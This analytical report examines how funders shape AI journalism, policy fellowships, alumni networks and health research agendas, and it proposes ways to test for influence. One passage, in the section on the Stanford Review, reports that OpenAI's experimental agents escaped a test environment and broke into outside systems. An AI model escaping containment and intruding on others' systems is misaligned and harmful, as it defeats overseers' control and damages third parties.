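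Tarbell's newest program gives it more influence over what newsrooms cover. In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would make grants directly to newsrooms through the end of 2027. The first, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR will get another $250,000 for a desk that covers AI, politics and money. Tarbell's earlier grants to journalists were at most $20,000. Its priorities for the new fund include reporting on the leading AI companies and on how they and their political allies influence regulation. Roose, who benefits from the funding but is in a position to know, said that Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

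### OpenAI's complaint and the Examiner's count

In October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) described subpoenas that OpenAI had sent to at least seven nonprofits critical of the company, as part of its court fight with Elon Musk. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story. Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. The company objected that one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI, was also a donor to Tarbell. It did not object to the facts in the story. NBC added a disclosure.

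OpenAI was right about the disclosure, which readers should have had from the start. Its complaint is weaker as an argument about influence, because Trace puts the institute's gifts at $150,000, about 0.6% of Tarbell's money. Coefficient Giving is a far more important donor, but its funding would seldom be disclosed under a rule that covered only donors who appear in the story. Crosson answered that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of dealing with the findings.

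The Washington Examiner made a broader charge that November. In *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, it reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It gave no comparable figure for other AI reporters, who also write a great deal about safety and regulation. Its examples also fit poorly with its theory. They included cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centers' energy use, which are present-day problems that critics of effective altruism accuse the movement of neglecting. If fellows wrote about these problems often, the funders' concern with catastrophe was not keeping other topics out of their coverage.

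In September 2026 the Examiner suggested a different motive. Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, were backing groups that warn about AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and Tallinn and Coefficient Giving together account for 97% of the money that Trace records for Tarbell. These financial ties would matter if the fellows were gentler with Anthropic than other reporters are. Tani wrote that some of the fellows' stories had been critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and some had been positive about AI. These examples are evidence against uniform favoritism, but they don't measure how the fellows' coverage compares with that of other reporters.

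A smaller conflict of interest has had less attention. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 gift to Tarbell through Manifund. He said the Tarbell fellows who had interviewed him were better prepared and made fewer errors than most journalists, and added that he didn't mean they agreed with him. He may well be right about their accuracy, but he was helping to pay for reporters who might quote him again.

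### The Gates Foundation and the press

The Gates Foundation's journalism grants raised the same problem earlier and involved much more money. For *Journalism's Gates Keepers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020), the freelance journalist Tim Schwab examined nearly 20,000 of the foundation's grants and found more than $250 million for journalism. Much of the foundation's work is in global health, so it was paying for coverage of a field in which it was also one of the largest funders.

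Schwab opened with an NPR report on a housing experiment that the foundation helped finance. Every expert in the report had a connection to the foundation, and so did NPR, which disclosed its funding in a note at the end. The reporter said the money played no part in the story. Even if that is true, a funder this large can influence coverage without contacting a newsroom, because it supports so many of the people a conscientious reporter would call. Hobbhahn's gift is a very small example of the same thing. Schwab also criticized two New York Times columnists for writing about Gates-backed projects without mentioning that the foundation supported a journalism nonprofit they had helped found.

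Schwab couldn't count all the foundation's media funding, because it published its grants but not its contracts with media companies. He also chose his examples and did not compare funded coverage with unfunded coverage. His examples show that conflicts existed and that some went undisclosed, but not how much the foundation's money changed health reporting overall. Schwab himself did the work on a fellowship from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which gives grants to journalists.

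### Who funds the outlets covering the dispute

Several of the outlets that have reported on AI talent programs have ties to Tarbell.

| Outlet | Part in the dispute | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Reported on Congress's lack of AI expertise | Tarbell publishes it, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder |
| NBC News | Ran the story about OpenAI's subpoenas | Hosted the Tarbell fellow who wrote it |
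| Semafor | Revealed OpenAI's complaint | Had a Tarbell fellow for several weeks in 2025 and published none of the fellow's work |
| Fortune | Repeated Politico's findings about Horizon in 2023 | Now a Tarbell partner newsroom |

Transformer's tie matters most because its reporting supports the main argument for fellowships like Horizon's. Veronica Irwin, who reported on the House's shortage of AI staffers, writes for it. In *Editorial standards and ethics*, Transformer says it covers AI on the view that transformative AI may be near and could pose risks to society as a whole. It promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on its funders or interviews their employees, but the promise doesn't clearly extend to other groups those funders have supported, such as Horizon. Transformer did, however, quote Kevin Kosar's doubts about relying on private money.

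The Washington Examiner has no known tie to Tarbell, but it is a conservative outlet with its own view of effective altruism. Semafor has had disclosure problems unrelated to AI. Katz (2026) examined Semafor's $100,000 deal with Trump adviser Jason Miller in *The Real Cost of Semafor's $100,000 Speaker Booker Conflict*. Semafor has since disclosed its paid relationships with Miller and other consultants in notes added to 11 articles and newsletters, according to Editor and Publisher's *Semafor adds disclosures about payments to political consultants*.

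OpenAI also funds journalism. In September 2026 it committed another $10 million, half of it in credits for its products, to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships for local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). It has also bought a media outlet, which The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* interprets as an attempt to steer public discussion of AI.

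The Pulitzer Center's AI accountability fellowship is openly skeptical of the view that critics attribute to Tarbell's donors. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Center accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and presents its nine new fellows as reporters on AI's current effects. One of them works at The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which has also hosted Tarbell fellows.

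### A fair test of coverage

All this reporting is public, so a researcher could measure Tarbell's effect on it much more easily than Horizon's effect on legislation. The obvious comparison, between a fellow and colleagues of similar experience who cover AI at the same outlet, can badly mislead because editors divide the work among them.

In an invented example, a newsroom publishes 100 AI stories a year, 10 of them about catastrophic risk. A fellow joins and writes 40 more, 16 of them about catastrophic risk. If the other reporters' coverage doesn't change, the topic's share rises from 10% to 19% (26 of 140). But if the editors assign all catastrophic risk stories to the fellow and the others write their 100 stories on other AI topics, the share rises only to 11% (16 of 140). The fellow would then look extreme compared with the other reporters (40% against zero), even though the newsroom's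 overall coverage has hardly changed.

The researcher should therefore apply difference-in-differences to whole outlets, comparing them with similar outlets that had no fellow. If the comparison outlets went from 10% to 15% that year because catastrophic risk was in the news, the fellow added about 4 points in the first case. In the second case, the newsroom ended up about 4 points below where it would otherwise have been.

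Someone also has to decide what each story is about, ideally without knowing who wrote it. The researcher could remove bylines, outlet names and disclosures, mix the fellows' stories with others, and have two people classify each one by subject, tone and the experts it quotes. Simple agreement between the two is a poor check when a category is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

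If both people put 10% of stories under catastrophic risk, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, which suggests that the definition needs revising before anyone counts the stories.

The researcher could use the same stories to test the charge about Anthropic. If the fellows were protecting the company, their coverage should favor Anthropic over OpenAI more than their colleagues' coverage does. The researcher could also count corrections to check Hobbhahn's claim about accuracy. But the sample would be small, because Tarbell had 16 fellows in 2025, and 30 stories by one reporter provide much less evidence than one story each by 30 reporters.

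Even a clear outlet-level result wouldn't separate the effect of Tarbell's training from the effect of its selection of fellows. The best comparison group for doing that is the applicants who reached the newsroom interviews but didn't get a place. Tarbell knows who they are, and many have presumably continued to publish.

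## Alumni careers and referral networks

A policy fellowship lasts a year or two, but a fellow who stays in Washington may eventually run an office, choose its staff and recommend friends for jobs elsewhere. This influence can build up even if the program never grows. For example, if a hypothetical program trains 30 fellows a year, 27 of them take policy jobs afterwards, and 10% of the alumni still in policy leave each year, about 176 alumni will work in policy after ten years. That number eventually levels off at 270 (27 / 0.1).

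The size of this group doesn't measure the program's influence, though. Some of the 270 would have worked in policy anyway. The rest affect policy only if they work, hire or recommend differently from whoever would otherwise have had their jobs.

### What programs report about their alumni

Horizon says over 90% of its alumni took full-time jobs in policy or government. Binghamton University lists the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and the Departments of State and War among the alumni's employers. In its earlier review, Founders Pledge reported that 100% of the fellows who had finished took such jobs, and every fellow it interviewed planned to stay in public service. The two fellows whose work on export controls drew the Washington Examiner's attention both received offers to continue in government.

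These rates are high, but they combine different outcomes. An alum who becomes a career civil servant counts the same as one who joins a think tank, even one funded by the fellowship's own donor. The count also leaves out people whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service helped but did not make fellows. Horizon wrote in a job advertisement that it had helped "hundreds of professionals" in its first three years.

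AAAS has run its fellowships since 1973, and its *Program History* reports 4,645 alumni and a 2024–25 class of 281. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026), a press release for new fellows to adapt, says that many alumni remain in policy while others go to universities, companies or nonprofits.

On its alumni site, AAAS reports that 88% of alumni gained lasting professional connections and 76% "continued to advocate for specific policy." That advocacy could be for anything from more research funding to a pesticide ban. A program can stay out of policy disputes while most of its alumni join them, and AAAS evidently regards this as a success.

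AAAS has also asked host offices about fellows' influence. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, hosted 133 AAAS fellows between 2018 and 2022. According to the final report on the contract, program managers met each fellow's supervisor privately for 10 to 15 minutes and asked, among other things, whether the fellow's "policy input is evident in office work" and whether the office was likely to want a fellow the following year. A supervisor who hopes for another fellow has a reason to be generous, and even an honest rating can't show what a regular employee would have contributed in the same job.

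The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows program takes mid-career health professionals and expects them to go home afterwards. A count of who stayed in Washington would therefore miss most of what the foundation is paying for. The program's own account, *Decades of Impact*, relies on alumni testimony. Philip Marion, a fellow in 1994–95, didn't think the fellowship had helped his career but said it had "absolutely" changed it. Coulton's *Bridging Practice and Policy*, which marked the program's fiftieth year, adds more recollections from alumni and directors. These stories can show how a fellowship might change someone, but the alumni who tell them are likely to be the ones who valued it most.

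### Fellows and finalists

A retention rate means little without the rate for similar applicants who missed out. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) makes this comparison for four American fellowships outside AI policy, including the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows Program. It covers 2,141 people from 17 classes, including both fellows and finalists who did not receive an offer or a placement.

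The researchers took job histories from public professional profiles, covering ten years before each person applied and up to nine years after. They used difference-in-differences, the method from the study of judges, to compare how fellows' and finalists' careers changed. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank, but it was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed, so the programs seem to have moved people between sectors. Finalists were more likely to work at universities (by 12 points), in professional services such as consulting and law (7 points) or at other private companies (6 points).

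Even so, 57% of the finalists worked in government at some point afterwards, so missing out on a fellowship evidently did not keep most of them out of public service.

This is much better evidence than a program's own count, but it has weaknesses. The programs rejected some finalists, and interviewers may have preferred candidates who already had firm plans to join the government, which the comparison can't correct for. Agencies can also hire fellows directly from some of these programs when their terms end, so part of the effect may come from an easier hiring process. Linos and colleagues couldn't tell which features of the programs were responsible.

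Subtracting the finalists' 57% from Horizon's 90% would be a mistake, because the first figure counts anyone who ever worked in government, while the second includes think tanks and doesn't measure how long people stayed. If Horizon's effect on policy jobs were also 30 points, then of every 100 alumni, 90 would have gone into policy, 60 of them even without the fellowship. The true effect could be larger, because Horizon recruits people with no policy background, who may struggle to get a first job without help. It could also be smaller if people who apply to Horizon are unusually determined. Horizon knows who its finalists were and could look up their careers in an afternoon or two.

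The result helps both sides of the dispute. Supporters can argue that fellowships do bring people into government. But, as critics argue, the longer that effect lasts, the more it matters whom the programs choose.

### From the Olin Institute to the White House

Foundations have been building careers in security policy for decades. The conservative John M. Olin Foundation paid for the Olin Institute for Strategic Studies at Harvard, which supported young scholars of war and foreign policy. SourceWatch's *John M. Olin Institute for Strategic Studies* lists sixteen grants from the foundation between about 1985 and 1999, totaling $4,719,832. The political scientist Samuel Huntington directed the institute's work in those years.

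Admirers and critics agree that Olin's campus programs were effective. The Chronicle Review (2016) wrote that they "molded and credentialed a whole new generation of conservative graduates and professors." It also quoted John J. Miller, who had concluded in a 2003 pamphlet that such efforts were "instrumental in challenging the campus left."

Miller is sympathetic to the foundation. He wrote the pamphlet for the Philanthropy Roundtable, an organization for conservative donors, and a reviewer in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* called his later book on the foundation, *A Gift of Freedom*, an "excessively laudatory tribute" to its founder. Critics also have a reason to describe Olin's money as powerful. A list of former Olin fellows' professorships wouldn't show whether the fellowship made a difference, because young scholars who are good enough for a Harvard fellowship tend to get good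 jobs anyway. Testing that would again require comparing the fellows with the people Harvard turned down.

The Olin fellowship also had an influence that counting its alumni would miss. After Harvard discontinued it, Dartmouth College modeled a program for five postgraduate scholars on it. In The Dartmouth's *Dickey launches fellowship program* (2012), the acting director of the center responsible called the closure an opportunity to "pick up the mantle."

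The best-documented case in AI policy of one member of a network hiring another comes from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Georgetown think tank CSET, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The newspaper used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records of how he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

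So taxpayers, not a donor, paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. Open Philanthropy had earlier helped fund CSET, where he and Matheny had worked together. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding.

The Washington Examiner also linked the hire to Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic sent the Trump administration a letter urging it to keep such limits. But the letter came about four years after Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House, so it is weak evidence of why Matheny hired Buchanan or what Buchanan was trying to achieve. The newspaper cautioned that the two men's ties to CSET did not mean its donors were dictating their opinions, since donors often support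 people who already agree with them.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had obeyed the law and the government's ethics requirements, and that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. This is a good answer to the suggestion that someone outside government was giving him orders, but it doesn't explain how he was chosen. Managers often hire people they have worked with, especially in a small field, and Buchanan was an obvious candidate on expertise alone. To find out how much the personal connection mattered, we would need to know whom else Matheny considered.

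### Federalist Society judges

The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers founded in 1982, is the best-measured referral network that disclaims policy positions. It holds debates, has chapters in law schools and introduces its members to one another. It doesn't take part in lawsuits, take public stands on cases or endorse judicial nominees. Yet more than two-thirds of the people George W. Bush nominated to the federal appeals courts in his first term were members, according to *The Federalist Society's Influence on the Federal Judiciary* (Scherer and Miller, 2008).

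William Baude, a legal scholar and member of the Federalist Society, defends the Society's disclaimer in *FedSoc is a They, not an It*. He argues that the Society has no mechanism for taking positions and doesn't pick judges. Individuals such as Leonard Leo, a longtime Society executive, pick them, and Baude thinks it is a mistake to attribute their actions to everyone else in the network. But he accepts that sharing a network may make some judges more likely to be chosen. Baude may well be right about who is responsible, but membership could still predict how a judge will rule.

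Scherer and Miller tested this on two issues where a conservative vote is easy to identify: whether a court should exclude evidence from an allegedly illegal police search, and whether Congress had intruded on the rights of states. They identified members from the questionnaires that nominees submit to the Senate, and used newspaper reports as well because some members had left the Society off their forms. They then estimated how often members and otherwise similar non-members would vote conservatively. The table gives their predictions for a judge in the ideological middle of each president's appointees.

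| Appointing president | States' rights: nonmember | States' rights: member | Police searches: nonmember | Police searches: member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | 70% | 94% | 42% | 78% |
| George W. Bush | 66% | 93% | 41% | 78% |

The comparable figures for the middle Clinton appointee were 37% on states' rights and 34% on searches. So on searches, Republican appointees outside the Society voted much more like Clinton's appointees than like Society members.

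These gaps are large, but the sample probably exaggerates how much members differ in everyday cases. Scherer and Miller looked only at decisions where the appeals judges disagreed with one another or overturned the lower court, and most appeals involve neither. The states' rights estimate also comes from just 229 votes.

They offered two explanations. The Society might attract lawyers who are already very conservative (a selection effect), or it might convert more moderate ones (a treatment effect). They couldn't separate the two. A proper test would compare a judge's rulings before and after joining, as Ash and colleagues did with the economics course, but Republican presidents choose these judges partly because they are already members.

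The evidence on the Supreme Court is less informative than its size suggests. *The consistency of Federalist Society-affiliated U.S. supreme court justices* (Komatsu and Collins, 2025) analyzed almost 25,000 votes from 1986 to 2022. Justices with ties to the Society were 9.5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively than the others, after adjusting for ideology, and 11 points more likely than other Republican appointees. They also voted against their usual side less often.

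But the votes on the Society's side of the comparison all come from seven justices. Every justice a Republican president has put on the Court since 1990 has had ties to the Society, so the comparison is largely between older and newer Republican appointees. Presidents also became more careful about nominees' ideology over the same period, partly because David Souter, whom the first President Bush appointed in 1990, often voted with the liberals. Komatsu and Collins call their study descriptive and leave the cause to later research.

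In *The Conservative Ideological Drift of Federalist Society-Associated Justices*, Lynch came closer to testing for conversion by following the same justices over time. On a voting scale from about −4.5 (liberal) to 4.2 (conservative), justices with ties to the Society moved right by an average of 0.05 points a year, while other Republican appointees moved left by 0.07. Lynch attributes this to group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme together. However, Lynch found no sign that justices drifted faster when more of their colleagues had ties to the Society, as one might expect if group polarization were the cause. The polarizing group could be the wider network of lawyers, or the drift could have a different cause, such as changes in the cases the Court chooses to hear.

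Horizon's statement that it takes no policy positions is weak evidence about what its alumni do, because the Federalist Society can truthfully say something similar and membership still strongly predicts judges' votes. The comparison is limited, since the Society has an openly conservative and libertarian outlook and presidents have sought out its members because of it, whereas a Senate committee that hires a Horizon alum may just want someone who understands chips. Nobody appears to have compared the work of Horizon's alumni with that of other technology staff in similar jobs.

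### How many ties to expect by chance

Journalists who investigate talent programs often trace connections between people, employers and donors. Network analysis is a systematic way to do this. It treats people and organizations as nodes, and connections such as jobs or grants as ties. Centrality measures how important a node's position is. The simplest measure, degree, is a node's number of ties. Betweenness is how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others, which is useful for finding people who pass on information or job leads.

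CSET would be central in a map of this dispute. Matheny, Buchanan, Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programs all worked there, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, as the Washington Examiner reported. But tracing any one organization's former employees puts that organization at the center of the map. To test whether CSET is unusually central, a researcher would first have to list everyone in the field by a rule that doesn't depend on CSET, such as everyone who held a certain kind of job in a given year.

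The researcher also needs a chance baseline, which is the number of ties that would exist without any coordination. Suppose that one funder supports organizations that account for 30% of the jobs in a field, and that a person has had four jobs in that field. If each job is an independent draw, the chance that none of the four was at a funded organization is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the person has a 76% chance of at least one tie to the funder. For two colleagues with four past jobs each, the chance that at least one of them has a tie is 94%.

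Suppose a reporter looks into 20 officials and finds that 17 have a tie to this funder. The expected number is about 15, and chance alone would produce 17 or more about a quarter of the time, so the finding is less damning than it sounds.

Someone who has worked at one funded group is more likely to move to another, so career moves aren't independent and the ties concentrate in fewer people. If everyone stayed with the same kind of employer for life, only 30% of people would have a tie. A better baseline is the share with ties among real people with similar jobs and careers of similar length. If 17 of the 20 officials had ties but only 8 of 20 comparable officials did, the difference would need explaining.

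The number of ties also depends on what counts as a tie. If each of five kinds of connection independently applied to 20% of the field, 67% of people would have at least one. Indirect ties add up even faster. In a field of 1,000 people who each know 20 others, a person could share an acquaintance with as many as 380 people they don't know.

Critics could fairly reply that a high baseline is itself a problem. If three-quarters of the people in a field have worked for organizations funded by the same donor, that donor has an unusual amount of influence over who can make a career there. This is evidence of concentration in the field, but it doesn't show that any particular person with a tie to the donor was acting on its behalf.

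### The Stanford Review's investigation

The baseline matters for the most ambitious recent attempt to trace the network, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). The article, published in October 2026 by the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI.

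On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a way to shut such systems down. On July 28, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organize the letter.

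Wang traced Guidelight's leaders (Page Hedley and Steven Adler) and Encode's donors to effective altruism. Most of these ties are documented in public records and are easy to check, but they vary a lot in strength.

| Tie | What it connects | How much it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at a movement conference in 2016 | Person to movement | Good evidence of a long-standing interest |
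| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | Person to employer to funder | A current tie, but to a different organization from the one behind the letter |
| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25, and Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund | Person to employer to former funder | Very little, since FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley had the job |
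| Adler gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group that Anthropic primarily funds | Person to committee to group to company | Little about who directed Adler, since money went from Adler to the committee |

The article also notes that Lieu and Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced an amended AI bill on the same day, had taken donations from Anthropic. Companies can't legally give to federal candidates, so such totals combine gifts from employees with gifts from a company's political committee. These donations don't show that Anthropic asked for either bill.

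It's reasonable to conclude from the stronger ties that some of the letter's organizers came out of the effective altruism movement, which isn't surprising, since people in the movement were worrying about advanced AI long before most others were. But a shared background is much weaker evidence of a premeditated plan. People with similar beliefs often react to the same event in the same week without coordinating, and this event would have alarmed many people outside the movement too. The organizers' past jobs also don't explain why 1,300 employees agreed to sign.

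Wang could have tested the theory by applying the same search to a comparison group, such as leaders of AI policy nonprofits that stayed out of the campaign. If those leaders had as many ties to Coefficient Giving and the forum, the ties would be weak evidence of who organized the letter. Messages from before July 21, early drafts of the letter or a grant for the campaign would be better evidence of a plan.

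## How funders' priorities shape research and expertise

A funder can change a field's expertise by picking a topic and paying for jobs in it. Some of the jobs go to people who already care about the topic, and others go to people drawn by the funding. A few years later, a congressional aide looking for an expert is more likely to find one who works on that topic. None of this requires the funder to instruct anyone or to have a secret plan of the kind the Stanford Review alleged.

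In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers who study threats to public health, 20 work on engineered pandemics. A funder then pays for 40 more posts on engineered pandemics. If newcomers fill all of them, pandemic specialists become 60 of 140 researchers, or 43%. An aide who calls ten researchers at random will reach about four pandemic specialists instead of two, though nobody has changed their mind and the other topics still have 80 people. If the 40 instead come from posts on other topics, and nobody refills those posts, the specialists become 60 of 100 and the other topics lose half their people. Critics of a funder tend to look at the specialists' share, which rises in both cases, but the harm to other topics is much greater in the second.

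### The Gates Foundation and malaria

The best-known complaint about this kind of influence came from Arata Kochi, the malaria chief of the World Health Organization (WHO). In late 2007 he wrote a memo to the director general about the Gates Foundation's growing role in malaria research. The New York Times obtained the memo and reported its contents in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008).

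Kochi accepted that the foundation's money was crucial. But he wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked. He argued that each had a reason to protect the others' work, so independent reviews of research proposals were getting harder to obtain. He also accused the foundation of pressing WHO to turn the research it paid for into policy.

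The Gates Foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. In the late 1990s, the world had spent as little as $84 million a year. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that the foundation didn't second-guess its scientists or hold them captive, and that it encouraged outside review. A WHO spokeswoman called the memo the view of one department and said the committees that set WHO's policies included people besides Gates-funded scientists.

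Kochi's example was IPTi, a treatment in which babies get an older malaria drug at routine vaccination visits whether or not they are ill. *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) reconstructs the dispute from documents and 29 interviews with foundation staff, WHO staff and advisers, and researchers. In 2001, a trial in Tanzania found that IPTi cut malaria cases in infants by 59%. In 2003, researchers formed a consortium with Gates money and promised to move the treatment into policy and practice by the end of 2008.

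A WHO expert group recommended IPTi in October 2006, then withdrew it a year later after reports of severe adverse reactions in new trials. By then the foundation, frustrated with the pace, had commissioned its own review from the US Institute of Medicine. Several interviewees thought this undermined WHO. The review was favorable, and the WHO group endorsed the treatment in April 2009.

Kochi was therefore right that the foundation pushed, but WHO's experts resisted until they had more data, and those interviewed didn't think the outside review had changed the result. IPTi's effect shrank to about 30% once researchers pooled all the trials. The foundation's pressure didn't persuade many governments to use it. *Evaluation of health system readiness and coverage of intermittent preventive treatment* reports that by 2021 Sierra Leone was the only country using IPTi on a large scale.

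The foundation also funded studies of a similar treatment for children under five during the malaria season, and that process went smoothly. The trials had consistent results (the pooled effect was 75%), and the researchers consulted WHO and national programs informally instead of forming a consortium with a policy goal. WHO recommended the treatment six years after the first trial, compared with eight for IPTi, and participants called the process a model. This suggests that Gates funding itself caused less of the trouble over IPTi than the mixed evidence and the policy deadline built into the research program.

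Kochi's charge about peer review is harder to assess. A fair test would compare how Gates-funded scientists scored one another's proposals with how reviewers without Gates funding scored the same proposals.

The foundation is still one of the field's largest funders. The Star's *Top funders for malaria related research and development globally* (2025) puts its contribution at $174.5 million, or 24% of the total. All drug and diagnostics companies together gave $180.5 million.

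The Gates Foundation also pays for some of the data that people use to judge global health spending. In the 2000s it gave $105 million to create the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which took on tasks that WHO had considered its own. The institute's first director told McNeil that this was needed because WHO's member countries put pressure on the agency. The foundation also funds G-FINDER, a survey of who pays for research on neglected diseases. Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024* (2025) acknowledges core funding from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work. Even critics of these funders may therefore have to rely on data the funders paid for, though the funding doesn't make the data wrong.

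### Advocates in Germany

Funders can also shape which groups speak up for a cause. For *Private capital in a public field*, Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint (2026) interviewed 11 people who work on global health in Germany, at least two from each of five sectors. They also found that the Gates Foundation made 55 grants to German recipients from 2005 to 2014 and 201 from 2015 to 2026. Between the same two periods, grants to Germany from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, rose from £4.6 million to £75.4 million.

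Interviewees said organizations adjusted their themes to fit what the foundations would fund. They thought this favored infectious diseases and measurable technical fixes over health systems and the social causes of illness. One government official described a loop in which the Gates Foundation funds the Global Fund, the Global Fund pays nonprofits, and the nonprofits lobby governments for more money. Others credited the foundations with keeping programs alive as public budgets shrank.

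The foundation's grants for "advocacy and policy" show part of that loop. *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries* examined 261 of these grants in Britain, Germany and France between 2007 and 2024. British organizations received $267 million, and the foundation tripled its advocacy funding in Britain in 2012, soon after it opened a London office.

The interviews record the perceptions of very few people. Gerdkamp and colleagues approached 29 people or organizations, and several refused because they feared that someone would recognize their views or that taking part would hurt them professionally. We would expect such fear if the field depended on a few donors, but it also means that the people most dependent on those donors may be missing from the study.

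### Whether HIV money displaced other health aid

Between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, foreign aid for HIV grew faster than aid for almost any other health problem, and advocates for other causes complained that it was taking their money. The political scientist Jeremy Shiffman tested this claim in *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008). He used the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) records of donor governments' aid from 1992 to 2005 to compare funding for HIV with funding for population programs, health systems and the control of other infectious diseases.

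HIV's share of health aid rose steeply while aid for population programs stagnated. But total aid for health and population roughly quadrupled, so funding for some other causes grew too. Shiffman concluded that HIV funding had probably displaced aid for other causes, and that the growth in total aid had lessened the effect. His comparison of trends couldn't show what donors would have spent on the other causes without the HIV epidemic.

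Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tried to get closer to that counterfactual with a regression. They measured displacement in dollars, since a cause's share can fall while its budget grows. In simplified form, their equation for malaria was:

log(*malaria aid*) = α × log(*HIV aid this year*) + β × log(*HIV aid last year*) + *malaria aid last year* + *HIV aid to other countries* + country and year effects + controls + error

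A negative α or β means that when a country got more HIV aid than usual, it got less malaria aid than expected. The data covered 44 countries from 1991 to 2007 and came from the institute that Gates had paid to create.

In the working-paper version, Lordan and colleagues found that a 1% increase in HIV aid was associated with a 0.09% decrease in aid for a country's health system. They found no effect on tuberculosis aid, perhaps because people with HIV are especially likely to develop tuberculosis and donors fund the two together. They also reported that HIV aid displaced malaria aid, but their estimate is too large to be believable, so at most its direction is informative. They found no displacement in countries where no more than 1% of adults had HIV.

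Donors may have moved money toward HIV in a given country in response to need, because the disease was getting worse there. Lordan and colleagues still found the malaria result after adjusting for how common the diseases were. They couldn't make the same adjustment for health systems.

A later study of American aid shows why it matters whether funding is measured in shares or dollars. Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues (2024), in *‘Show me the money’*, found that health systems received 42% of US health aid in 1995 and 4% in 2007. Over the same years, the share for sexually transmitted diseases, mostly HIV, rose from 10% to 65%. Yet the dollars spent on health systems showed no significant trend between 1995 and 2019. Total US health aid followed nearly the same curve as HIV aid, so most of the HIV money was probably additional. Health systems missed out on the growth, but it isn't clear that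 they would have shared in it otherwise. Much of the decline in their share came in a single year, from 25% in 2006 to 4% in 2007, a drop so abrupt that it may partly reflect a change in how officials classified projects.

New money can still do harm if it draws staff away from other work. In *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different health services*, Grépin (2012) found that HIV aid to sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010 crowded out childhood immunizations in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers, but may have improved some maternal care, such as prenatal blood tests. In *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries*, Gaumer, Crown and colleagues (2023) described earlier research on such side effects of PEPFAR, America's main HIV program, as inconsistent.

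Grépin's result is probably the most relevant to policy expertise. A donor can double a field's budget in a year, but it takes much longer to double the number of nurses, or of people who understand both machine learning and administrative law. Until the supply of experts catches up, funding work on one problem may draw them away from another.

### Donors and self-censorship on nuclear weapons

In health, researchers could count dollars and vaccinations, but it is harder to measure whether money narrows what experts are willing to say. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) tried to measure this in the nuclear weapons field.

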